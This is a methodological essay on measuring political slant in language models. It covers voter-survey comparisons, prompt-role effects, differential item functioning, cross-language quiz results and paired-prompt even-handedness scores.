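Much of the difference comes from the people in each comparison. Aldahoul and colleagues measured consistency by coding answers as +1 or −1, depending on the side they favour, and calculating the variance. For such answers,

$$\text{variance} = 1-m^2,$$

where $m$ is the average answer. A variance can therefore be turned back into the share of answers on the respondent's more common side, which is $(1+|m|)/2$. For legislators and justices, that side is their own party's or bloc's majority.

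| Respondents | Variance | Share on the more common side |
|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress, bills | 0.19 | 95% |
| Language models, bills | 0.66 | 79% |
| Justices, cases | 0.30 | 92% |
| Language models, cases | 0.99 | 55% |
| Median voter, survey | 0.79 | 73% |
| Strong partisans, survey | 0.61 | 81% |
| Language models, survey | 0.60 | 82% |

(The shares are approximate, since some of the variances are averages over many respondents.)

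Language models pick their more common side about four times out of five, both on bills and in the survey. That rate looks moderate in Congress, where members vote with their party 95% of the time, but it matches the strongest partisans among voters. The models' votes are essentially split 50/50 only on cases, although Aldahoul and colleagues describe them that way on both bills and cases.

The questions differ too. The survey asks about familiar disputes such as abortion and gun control, while the description of a bill or court case often doesn't reveal which answer is conservative. Answers that have little to do with politics then move the score towards the middle. A language model that voted "Yay" on everything would also look moderate, since it would support both parties' bills. Real members of Congress also have party leaders and constituents to satisfy, whereas the imaginary member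 in the prompt has no party or district.

Combining different kinds of data is a known problem even when measuring politicians. Meisels, Huang and Tang (2026), in *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data*, note that positions estimated from votes, donations and campaign platforms agree strongly overall but only weakly within each party. These sources therefore reliably separate Democrats from Republicans but are much less reliable for ranking Democrats from left to right. Since most language models differ less from each other than the two parties do, their exact order on any one scale deserves little trust. Meisels and colleagues also warn that simply pooling datasets biases the estimates when one contains more information than the other, especially if they cover different populations.

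A language model can also be "more liberal than the average strong Democrat" without supporting any radical policies. Some strong Democrats give a few conservative answers, which pulls their average towards the centre, so a model that always chose the liberal option would be to the left of that average.

### What happens without the role

To test whether the prompt's wording mattered, Aldahoul and colleagues repeated the voter survey with five alternative prompts. Three kept the role but reworded the instruction, one removed the role, and one asked the model to answer as a language model. They measured agreement with the original answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They counted a refusal as a third kind of answer, so a switch from "Support" to a refusal lowered kappa.

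Among the 33 models that took a side on at least half the questions under every prompt, the average kappa was 0.77 for the rewordings, 0.72 when the prompt left out the role and 0.62 when it addressed the model as a language model. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that the exact verb in the prompt makes essentially no difference. That is reasonable for overall scores, since for a model that gives 82% liberal answers, a kappa of 0.7 means that about 9% of its answers changed, or roughly 4 out of 46. But each single-issue score rests on only four to eight questions, so a few changed answers could move it a lot.

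The averages also leave out the language models that the role affected most. The table gives the share of questions on which the model took a side, since only those could be compared.

| Language model | Told to act as a voter (reworded) | No role | Addressed as a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 98% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 98% | 76% |
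| Phi 3.5 MoE | 89% | 89% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% | 36% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 19% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 87% to 2% without the voter role. Its score on the voter scale measures how it plays a voter, and is almost no help in predicting how it would answer when asked directly. The role seems to make little difference for GPT-4o, which answers much the same way under every prompt.

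A role prompt also makes the answer hard to interpret. A language model told to pretend to be a US voter may give the answer its training favours or its best guess at what a typical voter would choose. Guessing alone probably doesn't explain the results, because an accurate guess would be much closer to the median voter, but single-word answers don't show how much each contributes.

### Does instruction tuning create the slant?

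Aldahoul and colleagues gave the survey to base and instruction-tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On the 2022 questions, the share of conservative answers fell from 37% before tuning to 20% after it for Falcon, from 26% to 17% for Llama, and from 46% to 20% for Qwen. All three tuned models were close to the average strong Democrat. They attribute the slant mainly to this later training.

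The evidence supports a large role for tuning, but the base models' scores near the centre may not reflect centrist positions. The researchers reversed the answer options to catch models that always pick the first one, and excluded Mistral Nemo because its base version did that. Reversing the options doesn't catch a model that answers "Support" to every question, because its answer is the same in either order. If some questions propose liberal policies and others conservative ones, that model would score near the middle. Tuning may therefore have made the answers depend more on the content of the question as well as moving them left. The base version of Llama already scored between weak and strong Democrats in the 2022 survey, so much of its lean came before tuning.

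### Can variance tell centrists from offsetting partisans?

Strong liberal and conservative positions can cancel out to a score near zero, and Aldahoul and colleagues hoped to detect this from the variance of each respondent's answers. But the variance is $1-m^2$, where $m$ is the respondent's average answer, so it adds no information to the average. Anyone who gives 23 liberal and 23 conservative answers has a variance of 1, whether they are a centrist who found every choice difficult or someone with strong liberal views on half the questions and strong conservative views on the rest.

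The second measure, based on the precision of each estimated ideal point, has a similar flaw. The survey measures positions most precisely near the middle of the scale, so respondents there look less consistent simply because of their position.

Comparing a model's averages across issues works better than using its overall average and variance. Suppose conservative answers score +1 and liberal answers score −1. One language model gives only conservative answers on half of the issues and only liberal ones on the rest, while another splits its answers evenly within every issue. Both have an overall average of 0 and a variance of 1, but the first model's issue averages are +1 and −1, while the second's are all 0. The second model could still be either a centrist or guessing.

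The issue scores from the 2022 survey show some offsetting positions. On each issue, a score of 0 is the position of the average strong Democrat, and 1 is that of the average strong Republican.

| Respondent | Healthcare | Gun control | Immigration | Abortion | Climate | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median voter | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | −0.21 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.34 | −0.26 | −0.52 |
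| Mistral Large | −0.21 | 0.06 | −0.46 | −0.34 | −0.26 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.21 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

GPT-4o is liberal across issues, while Mistral Large combines liberal positions with a conservative one on policing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks fairly moderate overall, but it is to the right of the average strong Republican on gun control and to the left of the average strong Democrat on healthcare. Such a wide mix is not typical. Across all models and issues, about half of the positions are to the left of strong Democrats and only about 3% are to the right of strong Republicans, so conservative positions rarely offset the liberal ones.

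Some of the most extreme scores may be artefacts of refusals. GLM 5 Turbo scores 1.92 on immigration and −1.23 on government spending, but only 19% of questions could be compared for it when the voter prompt was reworded. Its scores may depend more on how the analysis handled missing answers than on the few answers it gave.

### Answers to real political questions

Aldahoul and colleagues tested how language models respond without an assigned role or fixed answer options. They took political questions that people had asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and put them to five newer models. Three judge models classified each response by majority vote as liberal, conservative or neutral. The analysis covers 883 conversations. The summary measure, *net lean*, is the percentage of liberal responses minus the percentage of conservative ones. The first two columns below separate how often a model took a side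 from which side it took.

| Language model | Took a side | Liberal share of those | Net lean (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (original replies) | 19% | 66% | +6.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 83% | +23.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 24% | 88% | +18.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 86% | +14.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21% | 80% | +12.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 34% | 60% | +7.1 |

Mistral has a much higher net lean than Claude entirely because it takes sides more often. When Claude takes a side, it is slightly more likely than Mistral to take the liberal one. If Claude took sides as often as Mistral and kept its current split between liberal and conservative answers, its net lean would be about +26. Grok and the original GPT models have almost the same net lean, although Grok takes sides far more often.

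At least 64% of each model's responses were neutral, which a quiz with only "Support" and "Oppose" can't record. The classifications are rough, since the judges' average agreement was low (a kappa of 0.38), and some conversations have little to do with current politics. The judges classified 59% of Grok's responses to 66 prompts about alternative Nazi histories as conservative. Those responses make up about a third of all its conservative responses, and they may show a willingness to write fiction more than a position on policy.

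### Do these positions influence users?

Aldahoul and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance, on 1,523 people in the United States. Participants chose whether to support or oppose one proposal each on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For most of the proposals, they chatted with a language model for three minutes before choosing. For each issue, the researchers selected the models with the most conservative and the most liberal scores. In the *steered* condition, they gave the model hidden instructions to argue for its assigned side. In the *unsteered* condition, they told it only to stay on topic and behave naturally. Other participants had a deliberately balanced chat or none.

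Models steered to argue the conservative side multiplied the odds of a conservative answer by 2.16, while those steered to argue the liberal side multiplied them by 0.65. Unsteered models had no detectable effect, with an odds ratio of 0.98 (1 means no effect) and a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.17. That interval rules out an odds ratio of about 1.56, the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

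The revision reports no detectable effect of ordinary informational chats, an important change from the 2025 version, which reported that they could shift people's answers by up to 5 percentage points. It still gives an average effect of 3.5 points across all conditions and compares it favourably with campaign advertising. That average combines ordinary chats with steered ones, which had a strong effect, so it depends on how many participants the researchers assigned to each and is a poor guide to the effect of everyday use.

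The absence of an effect has at least two possible explanations. The unsteered models may have expressed their measured positions without persuading anyone in three minutes, or they may not have expressed them at all. By one of the study's checks, 50% of unsteered conversations ended on the side the model's score predicted, compared with 60% of steered ones. That fits the second explanation but isn't conclusive, because a conversation can end on either side whatever the model argued. The researchers' software saved the chats, so they could classify the positions the models took in them and compare these with the survey scores.

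## Whether a question works the same way for models and people

Placing language models and voters on one scale assumes that each question reflects the same trait, equally well, in both. If a model and a voter have the same political position but the model qualifies its answers on immigration, the immigration questions will misplace the model on the scale. Test developers have worked on this problem for decades, mainly to find exam questions that are unfair to some group of students. Their methods also apply to political quizzes, with some important limits.

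### Two ways a question can differ

A question shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) if it draws different answers from two groups whose members have the same level of the latent trait. Republicans and Democrats answer questions about gun control differently because their positions differ, which is what the questions are meant to measure. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, call this kind of real group difference *impact* and distinguish it from DIF, which is a difference between comparable respondents.

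*Measurement invariance* means that an instrument relates to the trait in the same way in every group. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing against giving human tests to AI, use the standard definition

$$F(X \mid \theta, g) = F(X \mid \theta),$$

where $F$ is the distribution of the answers $X$, $\theta$ is the trait and $g$ is the group. Once the trait is known, the group adds no information about the answers. For a single question, a simple linear version is

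$$X = \alpha + \lambda\theta + \varepsilon.$$

The intercept $\alpha$ is the average answer of someone at zero on the scale, the loading $\lambda$ is how strongly the answer reflects the trait, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. If only the intercept differs between groups, one group gives higher answers by the same amount at every trait level, which is *uniform* DIF. If the loading differs, the gap between the groups depends on the trait level, which is *non-uniform* DIF. In the two-parameter logistic model, a difference in difficulty $b$ produces uniform DIF, and a difference in discrimination $a$ produces non-uniform DIF.

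Psychologists usually test invariance in steps, checking first whether the questions group into the same traits, then whether the loadings are equal, and finally whether the intercepts are. If the loadings are equal but the intercepts aren't, we can't compare the average language model with the average voter, because part of the difference could come from the intercepts.

### A worked example

A hypothetical quiz includes the statement that the government should deport everyone who enters the country illegally. Among respondents at the same point on the political scale, 60% of people agree but 30% of language models do, because many models reply that it depends on the case, which the scorer counts as not agreeing. The odds of agreeing are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for people and 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 for models, so the odds ratio is 3.5.

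The Mantel-Haenszel test makes this comparison at several trait levels. It sorts respondents into groups by their total score, counts who agrees in each group, and combines the counts:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{\sum_k A_k D_k / N_k}{\sum_k B_k C_k / N_k}.$$

In score group $k$, $A_k$ people agree and $B_k$ don't, while $C_k$ language models agree and $D_k$ don't. The group has $N_k$ respondents in total.

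| Position | People who agree | Language models that agree | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 30% | 11% | 3.5 |
| Middle | 60% | 30% | 3.5 |
| Right | 84% | 60% | 3.5 |

The ratio is 3.5 at every position, so the DIF is uniform and the combined ratio is also 3.5. Language models on the right agree with the statement as often as people in the middle do, as would be expected if the models had been given a more extreme statement.

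The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which develops large American exams, converts the ratio to its delta scale:

$$\Delta = -2.35 \ln(3.5) = -2.9.$$

The minus sign means the language models agree less often than matched people. ETS sorts items into three classes, which Paek and Holland (2025) describe as negligible (A), medium (B) and large (C). An item falls in class C if the absolute value of its delta is at least 1.5 and significantly larger than 1, so an item at 2.9 is well inside class C.

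The statistical significance requirement is harder to meet with language models than with students because there are far fewer models. With 1,000 people and 30 language models at the middle position, the 95% confidence interval for the size of the delta runs from about 1.1 to 4.8. Running each model many times would not narrow the interval much, since repeated runs are not new respondents.

Logistic regression can test for both kinds of DIF at once. With $g=1$ for language models and $g=0$ for people, the researcher fits

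$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\theta + \beta_2 g + \beta_3\theta g.$$

A non-zero $\beta_2$ with $\beta_3=0$ means uniform DIF, and a non-zero $\beta_3$ means that the question reflects the trait more strongly or less strongly in language models than in people. In the example, $\beta_2$ is −1.25 and $\beta_3$ is zero.

Real hedging is unlikely to be this regular. If language models gave qualified replies half the time they would otherwise have agreed, regardless of position, then 15%, 30% and 42% would agree from left to right, and the odds ratio would rise from 2.4 on the left to 7.3 on the right. The Mantel-Haenszel test would still flag the item. But the test can miss the difference entirely when the two curves cross. Suppose the discrimination is 2 for people and 0.5 for language models, with the same difficulty. Then 12% of people and 38% of models agree one unit to the left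 of that difficulty, while 88% of people and 62% of models agree one unit to the right. The two odds ratios can average out to about 1. *Differential Item Functioning*, a chapter on these methods, warns that most of them mainly detect uniform DIF.

The measure above treats mild and strong agreement the same, so quizzes with four options need a different one. Zwick, Thayer and Mazzeo (1997), in *Describing and Categorizing DIF in Polytomous Items*, evaluated several alternatives, including the standardized mean difference, which compares the two groups' average answers after matching. With options numbered from 0 to 3, people at some position might average 2.4 and language models at the same position 2.0, even though everyone in both groups agrees. The difference would show that the models answer more mildly, which a count of agreement would miss.

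### Why the total score hides the problem

Suppose the hypothetical quiz has 40 items, agreement is right-leaning on all of them, and people at the middle position agree with each one 60% of the time. They average 24 agreements. Language models at the same position agree 30% of the time on the 10 immigration items and 60% of the time on the other 30, so they average 3 + 18 = 21. A person slightly further left who agrees with each item 52.5% of the time also averages 21, so the total can't distinguish the two cases. If agreement were left-leaning on half of the immigration items, the effects on the political score would cancel out.

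The distorted total also interferes with the test, because matching by total score pairs these language models with people who are further left than they are. The immigration items then look less affected than they are, and the models appear to agree too readily with the other 30. Researchers therefore match respondents on *anchor items*, which they assume to be free of DIF. Here, matching on the 30 unaffected items would pair the models with people who have the same political position.

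Researchers rarely know in advance which items are unaffected. They can start with the total score on all items, remove the items that the test flags from that total, and run the test again. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) covers this refinement, along with flagging rules and minimum sample sizes. The refinement works best when most items are free of DIF. If a researcher used the 10 immigration items as anchors by mistake, the test would flag the other 30.

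### Shifts that no DIF test can find

If every item is affected equally, there is nothing to compare it with. Suppose each item's difficulty is higher by $d$ for language models than for people. A language model then agrees with probability

$$\sigma\big(a_j(\theta-(b_j+d))\big) = \sigma\big(a_j((\theta-d)-b_j)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The right-hand side is the probability for a person at $\theta-d$. With $d=1.25$, a language model at 1 answers every item like a person at −0.25. The test would match it with people at −0.25 and find an odds ratio of 1 everywhere.

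Reversed statements, like those Faulborn and colleagues used, help if the cause is a general reluctance to agree, because they make the shifts unequal on the political scale.

General hedging is harder to detect because it pulls answers towards the middle from both sides. Suppose a language model answers as if its position were only a fraction $c$ of its real value, so that it agrees with probability $\sigma(a_j(c\theta-b_j))$. Only the product $c\theta$ affects the answers, so a model with $\theta=2$ and $c=0.5$ is indistinguishable from a person with $\theta=1$ who doesn't hedge, however the statements are worded. DIF tests can find hedging concentrated on some subjects, but finding general hedging requires evidence beyond the scored answers, such as a separate record of which replies the model qualified.

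### Evidence from personality and work psychology

Research on personality offers some of the most direct evidence that questionnaires work differently for language models and people. The problem was easy to see in 2023, because models agreed with both a statement and its opposite. Dorner, Sühr and colleagues (2023) presented this result in a workshop paper, *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models*. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) give the details in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. They compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with about a million people on a 50-item test of five broad traits, such as extraversion.

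Some items on the test describe an extravert and others an introvert. The researchers reversed the scoring of the introvert items, so both kinds should have given about the same extraversion score. They measured *agree bias* as the difference between the two averages on a five-point scale. It was close to zero for the average person, 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's bias was larger than that of 89% of people, but this was not statistically significant.

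In a second experiment, the researchers gave the same three models short descriptions of 100 fictional people to play. The answers did not group into five traits as human answers do, and the fit was too poor to test whether loadings or intercepts were equal. Yet Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of reliability, reached 0.94 for Llama 2, so a researcher who checked only reliability would have seen no problem.

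The position paper gives an example of an item that reflects a trait less strongly in a language model than in people. The statement about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things had a loading on open-mindedness of 0.60 for people and 0.25 for GPT-4, so the trait explained about 36% of the variation in people's answers and about 6% in GPT-4's.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the human loading comes from differences between 470 people, while the model loading comes from random differences between 100 runs of one model with no assigned personality. There is little reason to expect those random differences to follow personality traits. The researchers also recorded refusals as "Neutral; no opinion", which may have affected the loading. Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop new ones. Human tests do need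 to be validated again for models, but comparing language models with voters requires some questions that both can answer. Testing each item for DIF is one way to find usable ones.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, ran a better-matched test. They gave language models information about real people, asked the models to answer a personality questionnaire as those people, and compared the results with the people's own answers. In their first personality study, Gemma 4 31B reproduced the five expected traits whatever information it received, while the other models mostly reproduced them in part. But the loadings were not equal in any comparison between models and people. More than half of the items differed significantly, and the loadings were often stronger in the models. If the same happened with politics, a language model playing a conservative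 would give more uniformly conservative answers than real conservatives do, and would look more extreme.

Language models now seem less prone to agreeing with opposite statements. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) asked 37 models to answer 68 questions about work as if they were particular Lithuanian employees, and compared the results with real answers from 263 employees. All 31 models in a repeated test answered reversed statements in the expected direction. The models' average tendency to agree was only 0.24 standard deviations above the human level, although individual models ranged from −0.54 to +1.26.

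The language models' preference for the middle of the scale was more noticeable. They chose the midpoint an average of 17 percentage points more often than people did, and the endpoints 22 points less often. The prompt had told them to use the full range because several models kept choosing the midpoint in early trials. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also attempted a formal invariance check but left it out of their scoring because the statistical models did not converge reliably. Their results therefore show that language models and people differ in response style, but not which items work differently for the two groups at the same trait level.

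Questionnaires can also measure something in models that hardly varies among people. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 language models. A single dimension explained 47.1% of the variation in the models' scores. It was related partly to how readily a model endorsed statements about feelings and bodily experiences, and partly to how socially desirable the statements were.

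Some political items could have a similar problem. One Political Compass statement is "I'd always support my country, whether it was right or wrong." A language model might disagree because it opposes nationalism or because it has no country, and the quiz scores it as the same political answer either way.

These results all concern personality, work attitudes or other psychological traits, so they are a reason to test political quizzes but not a substitute for doing so. Aldahoul and colleagues compared survey answers from voters and language models, and those answers would be a good starting point. A researcher could estimate each question's properties from the voters alone, then check whether language models answer it differently from voters with similar overall positions. The comparison would cover only the left half of the scale, since every language model was on the Democratic side.

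A DIF test could flag a question but would not show why the model answered it differently. For example, the test would probably flag gun control, where Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers are unusually conservative. The model could be expressing an unusual but real mix of positions, and only reading the answers could show whether qualification or wording produced the result instead.

### One political quiz in three languages

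Research on politics has mostly compared a language model's answers in one language with the same model's answers in another. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) tested five models on the Political Compass in English, Spanish and French, using the quiz's official translations and running each version four times. The table shows the economic score followed by the social score.

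| Language model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.7, −3.9 | −3.5, −3.2 | −0.9, +0.3 |
| GPT-4o | −5.7, −5.3 | −5.7, −6.7 | −6.6, −7.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.7, −6.1 | −5.8, −6.7 | −7.4, −6.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −6.3, −6.0 | −6.3, −6.4 | −6.0, −6.7 |
| Mistral Large | −4.9, −5.3 | −6.6, −6.6 | −6.2, −7.4 |

Every model is economically left and libertarian in every language, except that GPT-3.5 is not libertarian in French. The order of the models is much less stable. Four or five of the ten pairs of models reverse their English order, depending on the language and axis. Two unrelated rankings would differ on five pairs on average.

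That count overstates how general the instability is. On the economic axis in Spanish, all four reversals come from Mistral Large, which moves from the right end of the group to the left. On the social axis in Spanish, all four reversals are among models that end up within 0.31 points of each other, too close to rank reliably from four runs.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues then tested how much of this came from the official translations. They resampled the statements to see which differences between languages depended on just a few of them, and 13 of the 30 differences held up. When they replaced the Spanish and French versions with new machine translations, 12 of the 13 kept their direction and held up to resampling again. The exception was Mistral Large's economic shift in Spanish, which shrank from −1.72 to −1.19. Three reversed pairs on each axis appeared with both translations in Spanish,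 as did three economic and four social pairs in French.

Rewording the statements within each language had more varied effects. GPT-3.5's economic shift from English to Spanish fell from +2.13 to −0.03, while its large shifts in French remained. In English alone, rewording the quiz moved four of the five models' economic scores 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right. The researchers collected those answers in separate sessions, so the wording may not explain all of the change. Still, the change is as large as many of the differences between languages. Scores on a second political quiz also varied by language, but often for other models or in other directions.

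As Levy Yeyati and colleagues state, this is not a formal latent-variable test of invariance. The study had no human respondents, and it didn't compare answers given at the same trait level. GPT-3.5 might have used the French answer options differently or expressed more right-wing positions in French. In the second case, its French score would accurately describe what French users get, and applying the English score to them would be a mistake.

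*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports a formal DIF analysis with language models as respondents, though it concerns ability rather than political slant. On average, 48.3% of the tested items in a set of maths problems worked significantly differently from their English versions, as did 31.8% in a broad exam benchmark. After correction with anchor items, the average shifts in difficulty were 1.14 and 1.50, similar to the 1.25 in the worked example. Political items may behave differently, but these results are a reason to test translated items individually.

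### A study that found few differences between languages

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Using 239 statements from European websites that match voters to parties, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, they found no significant overall difference between answers in English and answers in the other languages. But answers in German, Spanish and Italian favoured environmental protection more than answers in English did.

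The two studies measured different things. Weeber and colleagues recorded only whether each answer agreed or disagreed, so a change from *strongly agree* to *agree* did not affect their results, though it does change a Compass score. They also averaged over several wordings and analysed only the six of 15 language models that passed at least half of their robustness tests. This was a sensible way to find stable positions, but it probably removed models whose answers also varied between languages.

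Averaging over models can hide differences too. In the Levy Yeyati study, individual models' economic scores shift by between −1.72 and +2.13 from English to Spanish, but the average shift is only 0.05. Averaging can't fully explain why Weeber and colleagues found few differences, because they also found few when they tested each model separately. Their six models included a version of GPT-3.5, the model that shifted most in the Levy Yeyati study. For that model, the choice of questions and scoring seems to matter at least as much as the language.

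Weeber and colleagues also further trained two small models on left-wing or right-wing statements from English-language party manifestos. The models' answers moved in the intended direction in all five languages. This is good evidence that these models' positions in different Western languages are linked. It also fits the finding that most Compass scores stay in the same quadrant. But neither study supports assuming that a model's exact score in one language applies in another.

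### Could anchoring vignettes correct the scale?

Survey respondents can use the same answer scale differently. To address this, King and colleagues proposed *anchoring vignettes* in 2004. These are short descriptions of imaginary people, whom respondents rate on the same scale they use to rate themselves. Since everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in the ratings show differences in how respondents use the scale.

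Suppose a voter and a language model rate their support for lower taxes from 0 to 10. They also rate Anna, who would cut one small tax, and Ben, who would cut most taxes sharply.

| Respondent | Own position | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| Language model | 6 | 3 | 5 |

The voter's own rating is higher than the language model's, but it falls between the voter's ratings of Anna and Ben, while the model's own rating is above its ratings of both. Relative to the vignettes, the model supports tax cuts more strongly than the voter does but uses lower numbers. The vignettes provide the outside reference that a DIF test lacks when a response style affects every item.

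The method assumes that respondents understand the descriptions in the same way, and that they rate themselves by the same standard they apply to the imaginary people. The second assumption is doubtful for language models. Because of its training, a model may qualify or refuse answers about its own views but rate Anna and Ben directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, almost never took a side on the voter survey unless the prompt told it to act as a voter. Vignettes would not correct hedging that appears only when a model answers for itself.

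Researchers could partly test the assumption by asking a language model to write its view on a tax proposal and rate its own support. In a new chat, they could present the same text as the view of an unnamed person and ask the model to rate that person's support. A consistent gap between the ratings would suggest that the model uses different standards for itself and others. The test is easier to run on models than on people, who would remember what they had written. It requires a text that contains a position to rate.

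Vignettes look more promising for comparing languages. If a language model rates the same imaginary person as 7 in English and 5 in French, part of any difference between the ratings it gives itself in the two languages probably comes from using the scale differently. Researchers would still have to check that the translated descriptions mean the same thing.

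## Scoring slant, hedging and refusal separately in written answers

DIF tests and anchoring vignettes work with answers already reduced to a number. A written answer contains more information, so a researcher can score it separately for hedging, refusal and quality of argument. To measure slant with these scores, researchers use *paired requests*. They ask a model to argue for a position and, in a new chat, to argue against it, then compare the two answers. The comparison shows whether the model helps both sides equally, but not which side it would favor if the prompt didn't name one.

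### How the comparison removes a general habit

Suppose a judge model rates how much each answer hedges, from 1 (no hedging) to 5 (so much that the position is hard to find). Let $H_L$ be a language model's average rating when users ask for the left-wing case and $H_R$ its average when they ask for the right-wing case. Each average combines the model's general habit of hedging, $c$, with any extra hedging for that side, $u$:

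$$H_L = c + u_L, \qquad H_R = c + u_R, \qquad \text{gap} = H_R - H_L = u_R - u_L.$$

The general habit $c$ appears in both averages, so the subtraction removes it and leaves any extra hedging for one side. A positive gap means the right-wing case gets more hedging. Here are three hypothetical models.

| Model | Left-wing case | Right-wing case | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0 |
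| F | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | +1.2 |
| G | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 | +1.2 |

Model E hedges the most and has no slant. Models F and G favour the left by the same amount, although G hedges 2 points more on everything. On a quiz with midpoint coding, G would probably look more moderate than F, because more of its answers would count as neutral. Here both models get the same gap, and G's extra hedging shows up in its average.

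Subtracting one hedging rating from the other cancels out a model's general habit of hedging only if that habit adds the same amount to both ratings. The scale stops at 5, so if G hedged one point more on everything, its ratings would be 4.4 and 5, and its gap would shrink to 0.6. A model that hedges heavily can therefore still look less slanted than it is.

The gap also reflects differences between the two requests. One may be worded more strongly than the other, or the evidence for one side may be weaker, in which case extra caveats are warranted. But every model gets the same requests, so these problems affect all of them in roughly the same way. A difference between two models' gaps is therefore more trustworthy than the size of either gap.

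### Anthropic's three scores

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. The requests cover nine types of task, including persuasive essays, funny stories, analysis of evidence and direct questions about the model's opinion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers and gave three separate scores. *Even-handedness* is the share of pairs in which the model engages with both requests in similar depth and with similarly strong evidence. *Opposing perspectives* is the share of answers that include counter-arguments or caveats, so it measures hedging. The third score is the share of requests the model refuses.

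| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | under 31% | under 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | under 31% | under 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

(The post gives exact percentages only for some models. The upper limits follow from its statements about which models scored highest.)

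Grok 4 and Llama 4 hedge about equally often, but Llama 4 fails about a third of the pairs, while Grok 4 fails only 4% of them. A single score that treated hedging as neutrality would have hidden this difference.

The refusal score is needed because a model can be even-handed without being useful. *Clash of Languages* adapted Anthropic's grading instructions and reprints its version in full. Under those instructions, a pair passes if the model helps both sides or declines both. A model that refused every political request would score 100% for even-handedness, and only its refusal rate would distinguish it from a model that always helped both sides.

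The published hedging and refusal scores are averages over both sides, so they measure the general habit $c$ and not the gap. Claude Opus 4.1's hedging score of 46% could mean that it adds caveats to 46% of answers on each side, or to 20% of left-wing answers and 72% of right-wing ones. The even-handedness grade might catch the second pattern, but its instructions are mainly about whether the model helps and how well. Even-handedness also has no direction, so Llama's 66% doesn't show which side it helped more. Anthropic has released the test, and anyone who runs it could report all three scores by side.

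The ranking also depends on the setup. Anthropic tested its own models with the system prompt from its consumer app, which tells Claude to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. The choice of grader has less effect on the overall pattern. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of even-handedness grades, although Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed neutral answers that never engaged with the request.

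Newer Claude models score close to the maximum for even-handedness. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Most of the gain in even-handedness came from funny stories that argue a political position and from requests to persuade the user. A score of 98.3% is equivalent to failing about 23 of 1,350 pairs, so the test has little room to distinguish between good models.

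In the consumer app, Fable 5.1 also acknowledged opposing perspectives more often than any other recent Claude model. This is a change in style, and would matter for slant only if the added caveats applied mostly to one political side's views.

### Even-handed essays and one-sided choices

A model can write equally good essays for both sides of every pair and still lean toward one side when it has to choose. The paired essays test whether it can and will argue for a side it has been assigned, so they don't measure which side it picks when the prompt doesn't assign one.

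In published results, a score near the centre on a political quiz doesn't guarantee even-handed writing, or vice versa. When Törnberg and Schimmel gave the Political Compass to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored left of centre, although it passes 94% of Anthropic's paired prompts, which test whether written answers are even-handed. Llama 4 Maverick scored closest to the centre of their six models but was by far the least even-handed of the six Anthropic tested. GPT-5 scored further left than Llama on the quiz but was much more even-handed in writing. Three models are too few to estimate a correlation, and the studies used different prompts.

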